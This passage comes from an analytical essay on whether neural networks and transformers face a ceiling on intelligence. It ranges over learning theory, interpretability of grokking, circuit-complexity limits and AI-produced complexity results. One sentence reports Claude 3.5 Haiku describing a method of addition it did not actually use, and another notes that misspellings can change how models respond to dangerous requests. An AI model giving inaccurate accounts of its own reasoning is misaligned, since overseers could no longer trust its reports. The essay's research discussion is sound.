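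Other critics reject step 1. *Learning Matters* (Margolis and Laurence, 2011) argues against Fodor's later claim that no concept at all can be learned, and points out that people also learn by memorising and by being told things. In *Beyond Modularity* (1992), Annette Karmiloff-Smith described what she called representational redescription, in which a child who has already mastered a task re-encodes the skill in a form that other parts of the mind can use. In one of her experiments, children tried to balance blocks, some with a weight hidden in one end, on a narrow support. Four- and five-year-olds balanced most of the blocks by feel. Six-year-olds often did worse, because they placed every block at its middle and said the weighted ones could not be balanced. Older children succeeded. Karmiloff-Smith explained that the six-year-olds had turned a physical skill into a theory that things balance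 in the middle. The theory was wrong, but they could state it, apply it elsewhere and eventually correct it.

Redescription changes the form of knowledge without needing new outside evidence. At the 2005 symposium, Jean Mandler proposed a similar process for infants, in which the new descriptions are built from about 16 innate spatial notions, such as "container" and "start of path". The moderator, Jesse Snedeker, remarked that nearly all the proposed solutions contained primitives of their own. This is correct, but it counts against those solutions only if starting with primitives prevents a learner from forming new representations.

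### Two senses of "new" in a network

A network's expressive power is the set of functions it can compute across all possible settings of its weights. Training changes the weights but not the wiring, so this set stays the same. In this sense Fodor's conclusion is true of networks, as Rule and Piantadosi also note. But training changes which of these functions the network computes, so a network that produces gibberish with its initial random weights might translate Finnish after training.

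The best-known result about how much F can contain is the universal approximation theorem. George Cybenko proved one version in 1989, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved another in the same year, and Moshe Leshno and colleagues gave it a very general form in 1993. Take a network with a single hidden layer of N units, which computes

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N).

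Here x is a list of d numbers, the a's, b's and w's are the weights, and σ is the continuous function that each unit applies to its total input. If σ is not a polynomial, then for any closed and bounded region K of possible inputs, any continuous function g on K, and any margin of error ε > 0, there are some N and some weights that make |f(x) − g(x)| < ε everywhere in K.

The theorem allows N to be astronomically large, and N depends on g and ε, so no single network approximates every g. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find the right weights, or that f will resemble g outside K. It also covers only inputs of a fixed size, whereas the known limits of fixed-depth transformers concern inputs of growing length. Bui objects that the theorem addresses the wrong level of abstraction to settle anything about intelligence. It is indeed far too weak to show that a trainable network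 could be intelligent, but it does refute the claim that no neural network, however large, can approximate certain continuous relations between a fixed set of inputs and an output.

"Nothing new can be learned" is therefore true if "new" means outside F and false if it means something the network could not do before. Niyogi pointed out a similar ambiguity at the 2005 symposium. Developmental psychologists count the concepts a child can reach from the theory the child holds now, while nativists count those reachable from every theory the child could ever hold. An argument for a ceiling on learned systems would have to use "new" in the first sense, outside F. It would then also have to show that F contains no superintelligent function, which does not follow from the fact that training leaves F unchanged.

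### What training built for modular addition

Experiments on very small networks have shown in detail how much can change inside a network while F stays fixed. The classic example uses modular addition, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed value, as hours do on a clock. With a modulus of 12, 9 + 5 = 2.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of operations like this one and held back part of each table for testing. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. In one run, on division with a modulus of 97, the network reproduced its training examples almost perfectly within a thousand steps, which looked like memorisation. It took nearly a million steps to do as well on the examples it had never seen. The researchers called this late generalisation "grokking".

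Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had come to compute. Theirs was a one-layer transformer that added two numbers, a and b, with a modulus of 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The finished network works in three stages:

1. It turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same with b, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. This amounts to placing each number on a circle.
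2. It combines them by the school identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb), which adds the two angles.
3. It scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is correct.

With k = 1, wrong answers can score almost as well as the right one. For 100 + 30 the correct answer is 17, with a score of 1, but 18 scores 0.998. The network avoids such near ties by adding up the scores for several values of k. Nanda and colleagues found that it uses five (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, 17 gets a total of 5 and 18 gets about −2.

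They tested this account by removing parts of the network's output. Performance collapsed when they removed those five frequencies and improved when they removed everything else. They found that the trigonometric mechanism had been growing for thousands of steps before the test score rose. A penalty on large weights was essential in their set-up. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the general method needs smaller weights than memorisation to produce equally confident answers, so the penalty gradually favours it. The preference for short programs similarly favours a general method in the model of number learning.

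The algorithm was in F before training began, as Fodor would have insisted. But the training data contained no circles or cosines, and the untrained network did not use them to add. The representation was new relative to the starting network and its data, although mathematicians have known these identities for centuries. The network is also a toy example, since it can answer only 12,769 questions.

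Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) later showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that small changes in the design of such networks can lead them to learn a different algorithm for the same task, so the method that training finds isn't inevitable. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three mid-sized language models, none trained specifically for arithmetic, represent numbers on a helix and appear to add them by a similar rotation.

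A language model can also lack access to its own method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out the last digit. Asked how it got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. In Karmiloff-Smith's terms, the knowledge was in the system but had not yet become knowledge for the system.

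### The same picture from different networks

Modular addition is a favourable case, because training produced a compact method that researchers could understand. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that training often produces much messier internal representations, even when the output is perfect.

Kumar and colleagues studied networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and returns the colour there, so running it on every point produces the whole image. Each internal unit also has a value at every point, so researchers can draw what it contributes. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked from a set of mutated variants. The results included a skull, a butterfly and an apple. Kumar and colleagues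 then used ordinary gradient-based training to make networks with the same layout reproduce these pictures.

The two networks' outputs looked virtually identical, but their internal representations differed. In the bred skull network, units corresponded to recognisable parts and regularities of the face, such as its left-right symmetry. Units in the trained network showed jumbled patterns with no clear relation to a face. Changing a single weight in the bred network could open the mouth or make an eye wink, while comparable changes in the trained one distorted the image. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's condition "fractured entangled representation", in which information that belongs together is split into disconnected pieces and features that should be independent interfere with one another. They suspect that large models have the same problem, and that it limits their ability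 to generalise, be creative and keep learning.

The comparison does refute the common inference that a system which performs well must represent its subject well. Its bearing on large models is much less certain. Each trained network saw a single picture, and nothing in its training rewarded having a reusable notion of a mouth. Gradient-based training did produce an orderly representation in the networks that learned modular addition, which had to answer questions they had never seen and were penalized for large weights. Language models train on varied data that reward reuse, so one might expect their representations to fall somewhere between the two. The bred networks are also learned systems, since their parameters came from human feedback. If Kumar and colleagues are right, the fault lies with a training method, and learned systems as a class could still have good representations.

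### Can scale supply a missing form?

Some recent authors think that networks lack a form of computation that no increase in size would add. Seol (2026) notes in *The Giant Hippocampus* that areas of the brain's cortex differ in their layers and cell types, which suits them to different work. Transformers repeat one template for text, images and sound. Even in "mixture of experts" models, which send each input to a few specialised sub-networks, the sub-networks usually have identical structure. Seol compares the transformer to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, and argues that making a hippocampus larger will not turn it into a visual cortex.

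The best evidence for this comes from convolutional networks, image models whose wiring reflects that nearby pixels belong together. As Seol points out, they reached good performance with far less data than the transformers that came later. But this is a difference in how much data learning takes, since the transformers did eventually learn to classify images. Seol proposes a system of structurally different modules, including a convolutional one for vision and a transformer for memory. That system would also be learned, so even if Seol's diagnosis is correct, it identifies a limit of one architecture rather than of learned systems in general.

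Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, asks how any physical system comes to have representations. Wu means representations in a strict sense, which requires the system to use a state according to what the state is about and to be able to get things wrong by its own standards. A statistical encoding only captures patterns in data, and on Wu's account it remains just that however complex it becomes. Wu argues that the main philosophical theories, including Fodor's, presuppose representations in the strict sense in explaining how the first ones arose.

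If that is right, nobody can assume that scale turns encodings into representations of this kind. But Wu only diagnoses existing theories and leaves open whether training can do it. Wu also describes language models as achieving high cognitive performance without clearly having made the transition. On that description, a lack of such representations has not so far prevented high performance, and anyone arguing that it limits performance would have to say which abilities depend on them.

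Symbol processing is the most thoroughly studied candidate for a missing form. In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that the neural networks of the time could not explain why anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs". A system that combines symbols by rules has this ability automatically. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues conclude in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) that modern networks show comparable abilities when held to the same empirical standards as people. For example, about 67 per cent of the sentences produced by the early language model GPT-2 had a syntactic structure not found in any sentence in its training data. Networks can also acquire a preference for rule-like solutions through meta-learning, which trains them on many small learning problems so that they get better at learning.

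The same survey lists failures, including that capitalising or misspelling words can change how a model responds to a dangerous request, and that image models sometimes attach a property to the wrong object. New architectures alone did not solve the problem, since networks trained from scratch on perfectly systematic data still failed to generalise systematically. Language models have needed trillions of words, while estimates for a human learner range from 10 million to 100 million. But people also make mistakes with rules. They lose track of deeply nested sentences and judge an argument more leniently when they believe its conclusion.

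Griffiths and colleagues still see a role for symbols. They think symbolic systems describe the problems that minds have to solve, while networks may better explain the processes that solve them. They also stress that the successful networks were typically trained on the products of symbolic systems, such as language and program code. The results therefore show that a network can learn symbol-like behaviour from data with symbolic structure, but not that it would have invented language or algebra without such data. Few people would invent these on their own either. In Carey's account, for example, adults teach three-year-olds the count list before the children know what it is for.

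## What a transformer's architecture can and cannot compute

Training can only select among the functions that a network's architecture allows, so the architecture itself might impose a ceiling on learned systems. Theorists have proved limits on what a transformer can compute in one pass through its layers, which produces a single fragment of output. But these limits concern inputs of unlimited length, and the best-known ones depend on an unproved conjecture.

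### One pass as a shallow circuit

Theorists study such limits with circuits, which are fixed arrangements of simple gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. A threshold gate outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, much as a simple artificial neuron responds when its total input is large enough. TC0 is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve with a depth that stays constant as the input grows and a size that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow uses TC0 as a rough model of neural networks in *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity.

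The model fits transformers because of how attention works. At each layer, every position i in the text has a query vector qᵢ, a key vector kᵢ and a value vᵢ. Attention gives position i the weighted average

Σⱼ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) vⱼ / Σⱼ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ),

in which position j counts for more the better its key matches the query. All positions compute their averages at the same time, so a longer text makes the computation wider but no deeper. The work consists of multiplying, exponentiating, adding up n numbers and dividing. Threshold circuits of constant depth can do all of this accurately enough, and a fixed number of layers just stacks a fixed number of such circuits.

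William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that TC0 circuits can simulate one pass of any fixed transformer whose numbers have at most a constant times log n bits, where n is the length of the text. This assumption is mild because the limit grows with the text, while real models use a fixed number of bits, often 16 or fewer.

The class NC1 contains the problems that circuits can solve when each gate has only two inputs but the depth can grow in proportion to log n. It includes everything in TC0, and most theorists believe it also includes problems outside TC0. If they are right, no transformer, whatever its weights, can solve the hardest problems in NC1 at every input length in one pass.

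### Shuffling five objects

One of these hardest problems is to read a list of n shuffles of five objects and report the final order of the objects. The objects start in the order ABCDE. Shuffle P swaps the first two objects, and shuffle Q moves the last object to the front. P followed by Q gives EBACD, while Q followed by P gives AEBCD, so the order of the shuffles matters.

A person would probably lay out five cards and perform n shuffles one after another. This takes almost no memory, because five cards have only 120 possible orders, but it takes n steps.

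Working in parallel takes far fewer rounds. Any two neighbouring shuffles can be combined into one, so P followed by Q is the same as a single shuffle R that turns ABCDE into EBACD. In the list P, Q, P, Q, both pairs become R, and R followed by R gives DBEAC, the same order as applying the four shuffles one at a time. Each round of pairing halves the list, so 1,024 shuffles are reduced to one after 10 rounds, since log₂ 1,024 = 10. In general, n shuffles take about log₂ n rounds.

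Five is the smallest number of objects that makes the task this hard. With four or fewer, the shuffles have enough structure for constant-depth threshold circuits to get the answer by counting. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that with five, the task is as hard as anything in NC1. His proof builds a logical AND out of shuffles by doing X, doing Y, undoing X and then undoing Y. If either X or Y is missing, the remaining steps cancel out and every object ends up where it started. With five objects, one can choose X and Y so that, when both are present, the result is a shuffle of the same type, which can then serve as the X or Y of another AND. Each level of nesting makes the list of shuffles four times as long, so a circuit of depth log₂ n becomes a list of about n² shuffles, which is still manageable.

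If TC0 and NC1 differ, a network with any fixed number of layers must fail on some long enough list of shuffles. But if each layer can do one round of pairing, a network with a hundred layers can handle 2¹⁰⁰ shuffles, or about 10³⁰. If a round takes four layers, the same network can do 25 rounds, enough for about 33 million shuffles. If a round takes ten layers, the pairing method can handle only 1,024. The theorem describes what happens as the list grows without limit, so by itself it doesn't give the length at which a particular network fails.

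Networks can also learn to work this way. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), Belinda Li, Zifan Guo and Jacob Andreas trained transformers to compose permutations. They reported that the models learned to combine neighbouring permutations in a hierarchy, in some cases after using a shortcut to narrow down the possible answers.

The limit comes from parallel processing. A recurrent network, which reads one item at a time and updates an internal state, can follow any number of shuffles with very few layers, because it takes one step for each shuffle. Transformers largely replaced recurrent networks in language modelling partly because computers can train them on all positions of a text at once.

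The assumption of constant depth is debatable. A reader of Fortnow's post asked why theorists make it, given that larger models have tended to have more layers. The respondent conceded that it is hard to match statements about unlimited growth to real systems, but added that a "shallow" network still has hundreds of layers.

### How the limit moves when the system changes

A chain of thought restores the missing steps. The model can write down the order of the objects after each shuffle, so each pass only has to find the last order written and the next shuffle, then combine them. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) shows how much this adds. With about log n written steps, the gain is slight. If the number of steps grows in proportion to n, a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that reads its input once and has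 a fixed amount of memory, such as one that tracks the order of the five cards. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in time bounded by some power of n. The proofs assume about log n bits of precision and a slight change to how the model normalises its internal numbers.

That leaves out every problem outside P. Perfect play in chess on n-by-n boards is provably outside P, and deciding in general whether a map allows a tour below a given length is too, if P and NP differ. A chain of thought is also slow. A model might write a thousand steps to combine the items in a list, when pairing them in parallel could take ten rounds. *The Scratchpad Complexity of Autoregressive Multiplication with Hard Attention* (2026) studies how much intermediate writing an idealised transformer needs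 to multiply, but cautions that its bounds do not measure what deployed systems require.

Developers can also pad the input with blank tokens, such as a row of dots. A model processes all the blanks at once, so they allow more parallel work but add no sequential steps. Merrill and Sabharwal's *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that fixed-depth transformers with as many blanks as some fixed power of n can solve exactly the problems in uniform TC0, the version of TC0 in which one simple procedure generates the circuits for all input lengths. The proof uses an idealised form of attention that averages equally over the best-matching positions. Padding therefore lets a transformer solve everything in uniform TC0 but nothing outside it. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a padded transformer still cannot work out the result of a list of five-object shuffles when the list can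 be any length.

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers repeatedly, which increases its depth without adding weights. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that, for an input of length n, about log n repetitions are enough to simulate any finite-state machine or to decide whether a path connects two points in a graph. A conventional transformer with that many layers could do the same, since its layers can have identical weights. Doubling the length of the input then requires only a constant number of extra layers. If the depth were fixed, the width would have to grow faster than any power of n, under the usual conjectures in complexity theory.

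Transformers with both padding and looping can solve exactly the problems in the class NC if the number of repetitions grows as some power of log n. These are the problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly. Most theorists think that NC does not contain all of P. If so, these transformers cannot solve problems that seem to require many steps in a strict order, such as computing the output of an arbitrary circuit, where each gate depends on the gates before it.

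An external memory that the model can read and overwrite extends what it can compute further than any of these. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023), Dale Schuurmans connected such a memory to Flan-U-PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, and used the combination to simulate a universal Turing machine, a simple device that can run any program. He did not change the model's weights. The model supplied the machine's rules, such as which symbol to write next, while a short ordinary program looked up and stored text. The machine has few rules, so Schuurmans could check the model's response to each one.

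The only tasks beyond such a system are those that no computer can do and those that would take too much time or memory. Agents that can store files and run code already come close to this, except that their memory is finite.

Most of these results show that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. Still, they show that the limits of a single pass don't apply to transformers as people use them.

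### Why nobody has proved the limit

So far the failure on long lists of shuffles depends on an "if", because nobody has proved that TC0 and NC1 differ.

A simple counting argument shows that hard functions exist. There are 2^(2ⁿ) ways to assign an output of 0 or 1 to every string of n bits, and far too few small circuits to compute them all. But this argument does not identify any particular hard function. Proving that composing shuffles is hard would require ruling out every circuit of constant depth and polynomial size, including circuits that work in ways nobody has thought of.

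In October 2025, Fortnow noted that theorists could not prove that even one problem in NEXP lies outside non-uniform TC0. NEXP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, including all of P and NP. "Non-uniform" means that each input length may have its own circuit, even if no practical procedure could find that circuit. Fortnow compares this to machine learning, where a long training process fixes the weights in advance. He would be very surprised if TC0 contained all of P, though current methods cannot rule it out.

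Somewhat more is certain about transformers that use the same weights at every input length. Uniform TC0 contains only problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input length, and a classic theorem shows that a computer with polynomial memory can solve more. This proves, without relying on any conjecture, that no fixed transformer of the type Merrill and Sabharwal studied can evaluate in one pass every logical formula in which "for every" and "there exists" alternate. The argument does not apply to composing shuffles, which takes too little memory.

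Another way to avoid relying on the conjecture is to restrict the network's width. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu, 2025) proves that a decoder-only transformer with a fixed number of layers L cannot apply L functions, described in its input, one after another unless its width grows as some power of the input length. The theorem is unconditional and covers multiple layers, but it does not apply to a wide enough network.

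The best lower bounds for threshold circuits are far from what is needed to separate TC0 from NC1. *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) proves that some function of n inputs requires n^(2.5−ε) gates at depth two, for any ε > 0. The previous record, set ten years earlier, was below n². For 1,000 inputs, ignoring constants, the bound rises from about one million gates to about 32 million. The function comes from E^NP, the class of problems a computer could solve in exponential time if it received instant answers to questions in NP. Separating TC0 from NC1 would need a much easier function, a bound larger than every power of n, and a proof that works at every constant depth.

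Chen and colleagues prove their lower bound using Ryan Williams's method of deriving lower bounds from algorithms. Their algorithm estimates how often a certain combination of two such circuits outputs 1, and it is slightly faster than trying all 2ⁿ inputs. If every function in E^NP had small circuits of this type, the algorithm could speed up certain computations beyond a proven limit, so at least one function in E^NP has no such circuits.

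Lower bounds are much easier to prove for circuits without threshold gates. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) cites a 1986 result that, to decide whether the number of 1s among N bits is odd, a circuit of AND and OR gates with depth h needs 2^Ω(N^(1/(h−1))) gates, where Ω hides a constant factor. A circuit of threshold gates can do this with depth two and N + 1 gates. The first N gates test whether there is at least one 1, at least two, and so on up to N, and the final gate adds their outputs with alternating signs. For general circuits with no restriction on depth, Chukhin says, nobody has proved that any function in NP needs more than a linear number of gates.

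The natural proofs barrier, which Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich described in the 1990s, helps explain this lack of progress. Many lower-bound proofs identify a property that no function with small circuits has. Such a proof is "natural" if random functions often have the property and a program can test for it efficiently, given a function's complete table of outputs. The test then distinguishes functions with small circuits from random ones. But cryptographers have designed functions with small circuits that, if their assumptions are correct, no efficient test can distinguish from random. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold showed that TC0 can compute such functions, given standard assumptions about problems such as factoring. A natural proof against TC0 would therefore break the cryptography.

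The barrier excludes only one style of proof. Another style is diagonalization, which constructs a problem that every machine on a list gets wrong in at least one case. Diagonalization can avoid the barrier because it concerns a specially built problem rather than a property that random functions share. Williams's method draws on diagonalization but does not yet cover threshold circuits of every constant depth.

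### Limits that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Unconditional proofs are hard to find, so theorists have often based limits on stronger conjectures, several of which turned out in October 2026 to be false.

The most important was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set so that every condition in a list holds. Each condition has three parts, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and holds if at least one part does. Trying every setting of the variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. ETH states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

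On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic each released an AI-generated refutation of ETH. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm solves the problem in about

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

steps, even when the conditions have k parts instead of three, for any fixed k. Divided by n, the exponent shrinks towards zero, so it eventually falls below cn for every c. The shrinking is extremely slow. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant set to 1, there is no saving at 1,000 variables, and the exponent does not fall to n/2 until n reaches 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary 18-page proof that ETH is false, as Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

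The strong form, SETH, states that for every ε > 0 there is some k for which conditions with k parts require more than 2^((1−ε)n) steps. This means that trying every possibility becomes nearly the best method as the conditions get longer. SETH implies ETH, so refuting ETH also refuted SETH. The new algorithm also contradicts SETH directly. With ε = 1/2, SETH requires some k for which every algorithm needs more than 2^(n/2) steps, but the new algorithm needs fewer for every k once n is large enough.

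Several published limits on attention assume the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). The usual way of computing attention compares every position with every other, so its running time grows as n², and many researchers have looked for faster replacements. *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (Alman and Yu, 2024) proves that a single attention unit with small supporting networks can solve versions of the task of finding the most or least similar pair among n documents, each represented by the keywords it contains. Assuming SETH, it also proves that no algorithm running in n^(2−ε) time can do so when the list of keywords is long enough, which would exclude faster architectures such as Mamba. The paper cites two earlier ones that used SETH to show that computing or approximating attention itself takes quadratic time.

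These theorems have lost their support, but their conclusions may still be true, as Fortnow points out about results based on ETH and SETH in general.

There is still good reason to expect quadratic hardness in this case. Much of the argument relies on the orthogonal vectors problem, which is to decide whether two lists of N vectors of 0s and 1s contain a pair, one from each list, that never both have a 1 in the same place. The connection to SETH comes from splitting the n variables of a satisfiability problem into two halves, each with N = 2^(n/2) possible assignments. Each assignment gets a vector with one place per condition, containing 0 if the assignment already satisfies that condition and 1 if it doesn't. Two vectors, one from each half, that never share a 1 then correspond to a full assignment that satisfies every condition. An algorithm that solved orthogonal vectors in N^(2−ε) steps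 would therefore solve the satisfiability problem in about 2^((1−ε/2)n) steps, contrary to SETH.

The reduction works in only one direction, so a faster algorithm for satisfiability does not yield one for orthogonal vectors. Chukhin wrote in November that the conjectured quadratic hardness of orthogonal vectors was still open. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) confirms that quadratic hardness of attention still follows from that conjecture, as long as the dimension of the query and key vectors grows with the length of the text, however slowly.

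For a fixed dimension d, Huang and Chen found a faster algorithm, which takes about n^(2−2/(⌊d/2⌋+1)) steps, where ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down. In dimension four the exponent is 4/3, so a million positions need about 10⁸ steps instead of 10¹², ignoring hidden factors. At a dimension of 128, closer to that of real models, the exponent is 1.97 and the advantage nearly disappears.

Other conjectures have themselves failed. Theorists had believed that deciding whether three of n integers add up to zero takes essentially n² steps. Gasarch reports in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that Anthropic obtained an algorithm that takes about n^1.9992 steps, and a similarly small improvement for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. He suggests weaker conjectures to replace the old ones, such as a limit of n^1.5 steps for the three-integer problem,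 at least until AI finds a slightly faster algorithm.

Many results based on ETH survive in a slightly weaker form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to a hypothesis from 1990, which rules out only algorithms that take 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for some fixed ε > 0. The new algorithm is slower than that. For 3-SAT problems that can be drawn in the plane without crossings, the older hypothesis rules out a running time of 2^O(n^(1/2−ε)), where ETH ruled out 2^o(√n).

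None of these bounds would have helped much in arguing for a ceiling. The limits on attention concern how much computation it requires, and Alman and Yu's theorem favoured transformers, since it ruled out less computationally demanding alternatives for a task that transformers can do. But the episode affects how much confidence a structural argument deserves when it depends on an unproved premise about computation. ETH had survived for 27 years, and hundreds of papers had relied on it.

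### A lower bound that AI did prove

At least one of the autumn's results established a limit instead of removing one. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, a 1970s conjecture about circuits that add and multiply numbers. OpenAI released its own proof later that day.

Leslie Valiant's conjecture compares two functions of a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both add up products that take one entry from each row and column, but half of the products in the determinant have a minus sign. The signs allow so much cancellation that a computer can find the determinant of an n-by-n table in polynomial time, while the best known method for the permanent takes about 2ⁿ steps. If rows are workers, columns are jobs, and an entry is 1 when the worker can do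 the job and 0 otherwise, the permanent counts the ways to give each worker a different job they can do.

Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent with a circuit of additions and multiplications takes at least 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)) gates, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds outgrow every polynomial, because a fixed power nᶜ equals 2^(c log n), and both (log n)^(4/3) and (log n)^(5/4) eventually exceed any constant multiple of log n. Anthropic's bound does so slowly. With the constant in the exponent set to 1, it equals n³ when n is 2²⁷ and n¹⁰ when n is 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

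Both proofs end with a diagonalization. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thinks this step lets them avoid the natural proofs barrier. Days later, OpenAI also proved a lower bound for matrix multiplication that matches the best known algorithm. Gasarch writes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that the possibility of such a proof had never occurred to him.

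These successes make it unwise to assume that strong lower bounds will remain unproved. But they do not carry over to transformers, because a circuit that can only add and multiply may be much weaker than one that can operate on individual bits. As an example, Fortnow notes that deciding whether a shallow circuit of AND and OR gates ever outputs 1 is as hard as anything in NP, while deciding whether the corresponding kind of arithmetic circuit ever gives a nonzero result is easy with the help of random numbers. He concludes that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes, which include TC0 and NC1. It therefore appears that, at the start of December 2026, it was still unknown whether TC0 differs from NC1 and whether TC0 contains NEXP.

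P versus NP was certainly still open on 3 December, when Fortnow predicted in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he would not see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". He noted that a proof that P ≠ NP would have to show, among much else, that every possible set of neural network weights fails. A commenter replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months, so confidence about a human lifetime is misplaced. Aaronson is less sure about the timing than Fortnow and says a proof could come in a week or a year. He lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent when ETH was refuted, then raised it to 96 after VP ≠ VNP was proved.

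### From a bound to a ceiling

Even if someone proved that TC0 and NC1 differ, ruling out superintelligence in transformers would still require identifying an ability that superintelligence needs and the bound excludes. Composing arbitrarily long sequences of shuffles does not qualify, because humans can't do it either. A person tracking five cards at two seconds per shuffle would need about half an hour for 1,024 shuffles and would quite likely make a mistake. Even at one shuffle per second, 2¹⁰⁰ shuffles would take about 4 × 10²² years.

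The person with the cards is also using the equivalent of a chain of thought, with the cards recording the result of each step. A single pass is more like what someone can do at a glance. Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard observed in the early 1980s that neurons are so slow that the brain can perform only roughly a hundred sequential steps in about half a second. People recognise faces and understand short sentences within that limit, and they take longer or use paper for tasks that need more steps. Humans are intelligent despite this limit, so a fixed number of sequential steps per glance does not by itself rule out high intelligence.

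A bound on depth could still matter for some practical tasks. For example, a transformer that had to name the final state of the R pentomino in the Game of Life at once might well fail, since the pattern takes 1,103 steps to settle. But a system that can write and run a short program would have the answer almost immediately, so in a case like this the bound is a reason to give the model tools.

Proofs about harder classes would not rule out superintelligence either. Fortnow notes that even if P ≠ NP, neural networks might work perfectly well on the problems people care about, because the theorem would concern the worst cases at unlimited sizes. Human experts cannot solve those cases either, and a superintelligent system would only need to be far better than the experts at the cases that come up in practice.

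## Whether general intelligence is too hard to learn or to model

Even if a network could compute everything that intelligence requires, it might be that no feasible amount of training would find the right weights. Two arguments for this do not depend on limits to what a network can compute. One, from complexity theory, is about how long learning must take. The other, from the study of complex systems such as living organisms, is about whether anyone could obtain adequate models of those systems at all.

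### A theorem about learning human behaviour

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who is trying to build a human-like AI by machine learning under ideal conditions. Dr. Ingenia has error-free data, can collect more at will, and may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Each data point pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a person might show in it.

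They call the engineer's task AI-by-Learning. Given a way to draw such pairs from a distribution D, and a limit K on the length of a program, the engineer must find a program within the limit whose algorithm A satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ contains those that people might show in situation s, and n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. A random guess succeeds with probability |Bₛ|/|B|, and A has to beat that by ε(n). The engineer only has to find such a program with probability δ(n). Both ε and δ can be tiny, as long as they shrink no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. Suppose there are two possible behaviours, only one of them human, and a situation takes 1,000 bits to describe. With d = 2, a program that is right 50.0001 per cent of the time passes, and the engineer needs to find one in just one attempt out of a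 million.

According to the Ingenia Theorem, even this is infeasible, because no method can solve AI-by-Learning in time that grows only as a fixed power of n. The proof assumes that no fast randomised algorithm solves the hardest problems in NP, an unproved conjecture that implies P ≠ NP.

The hardness comes from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Its input is a source of pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, together with a size limit k. Either some fast program of size at most k predicts y from x perfectly, or no program of that size, fast or slow, does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to decide which. Two cases could hardly be further apart, but Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling them apart is intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues show that a fast learner for AI-by-Learning would make it easy:

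1. Give the learner the pairs (x, y), as if x were a situation and y a person's behaviour in it.
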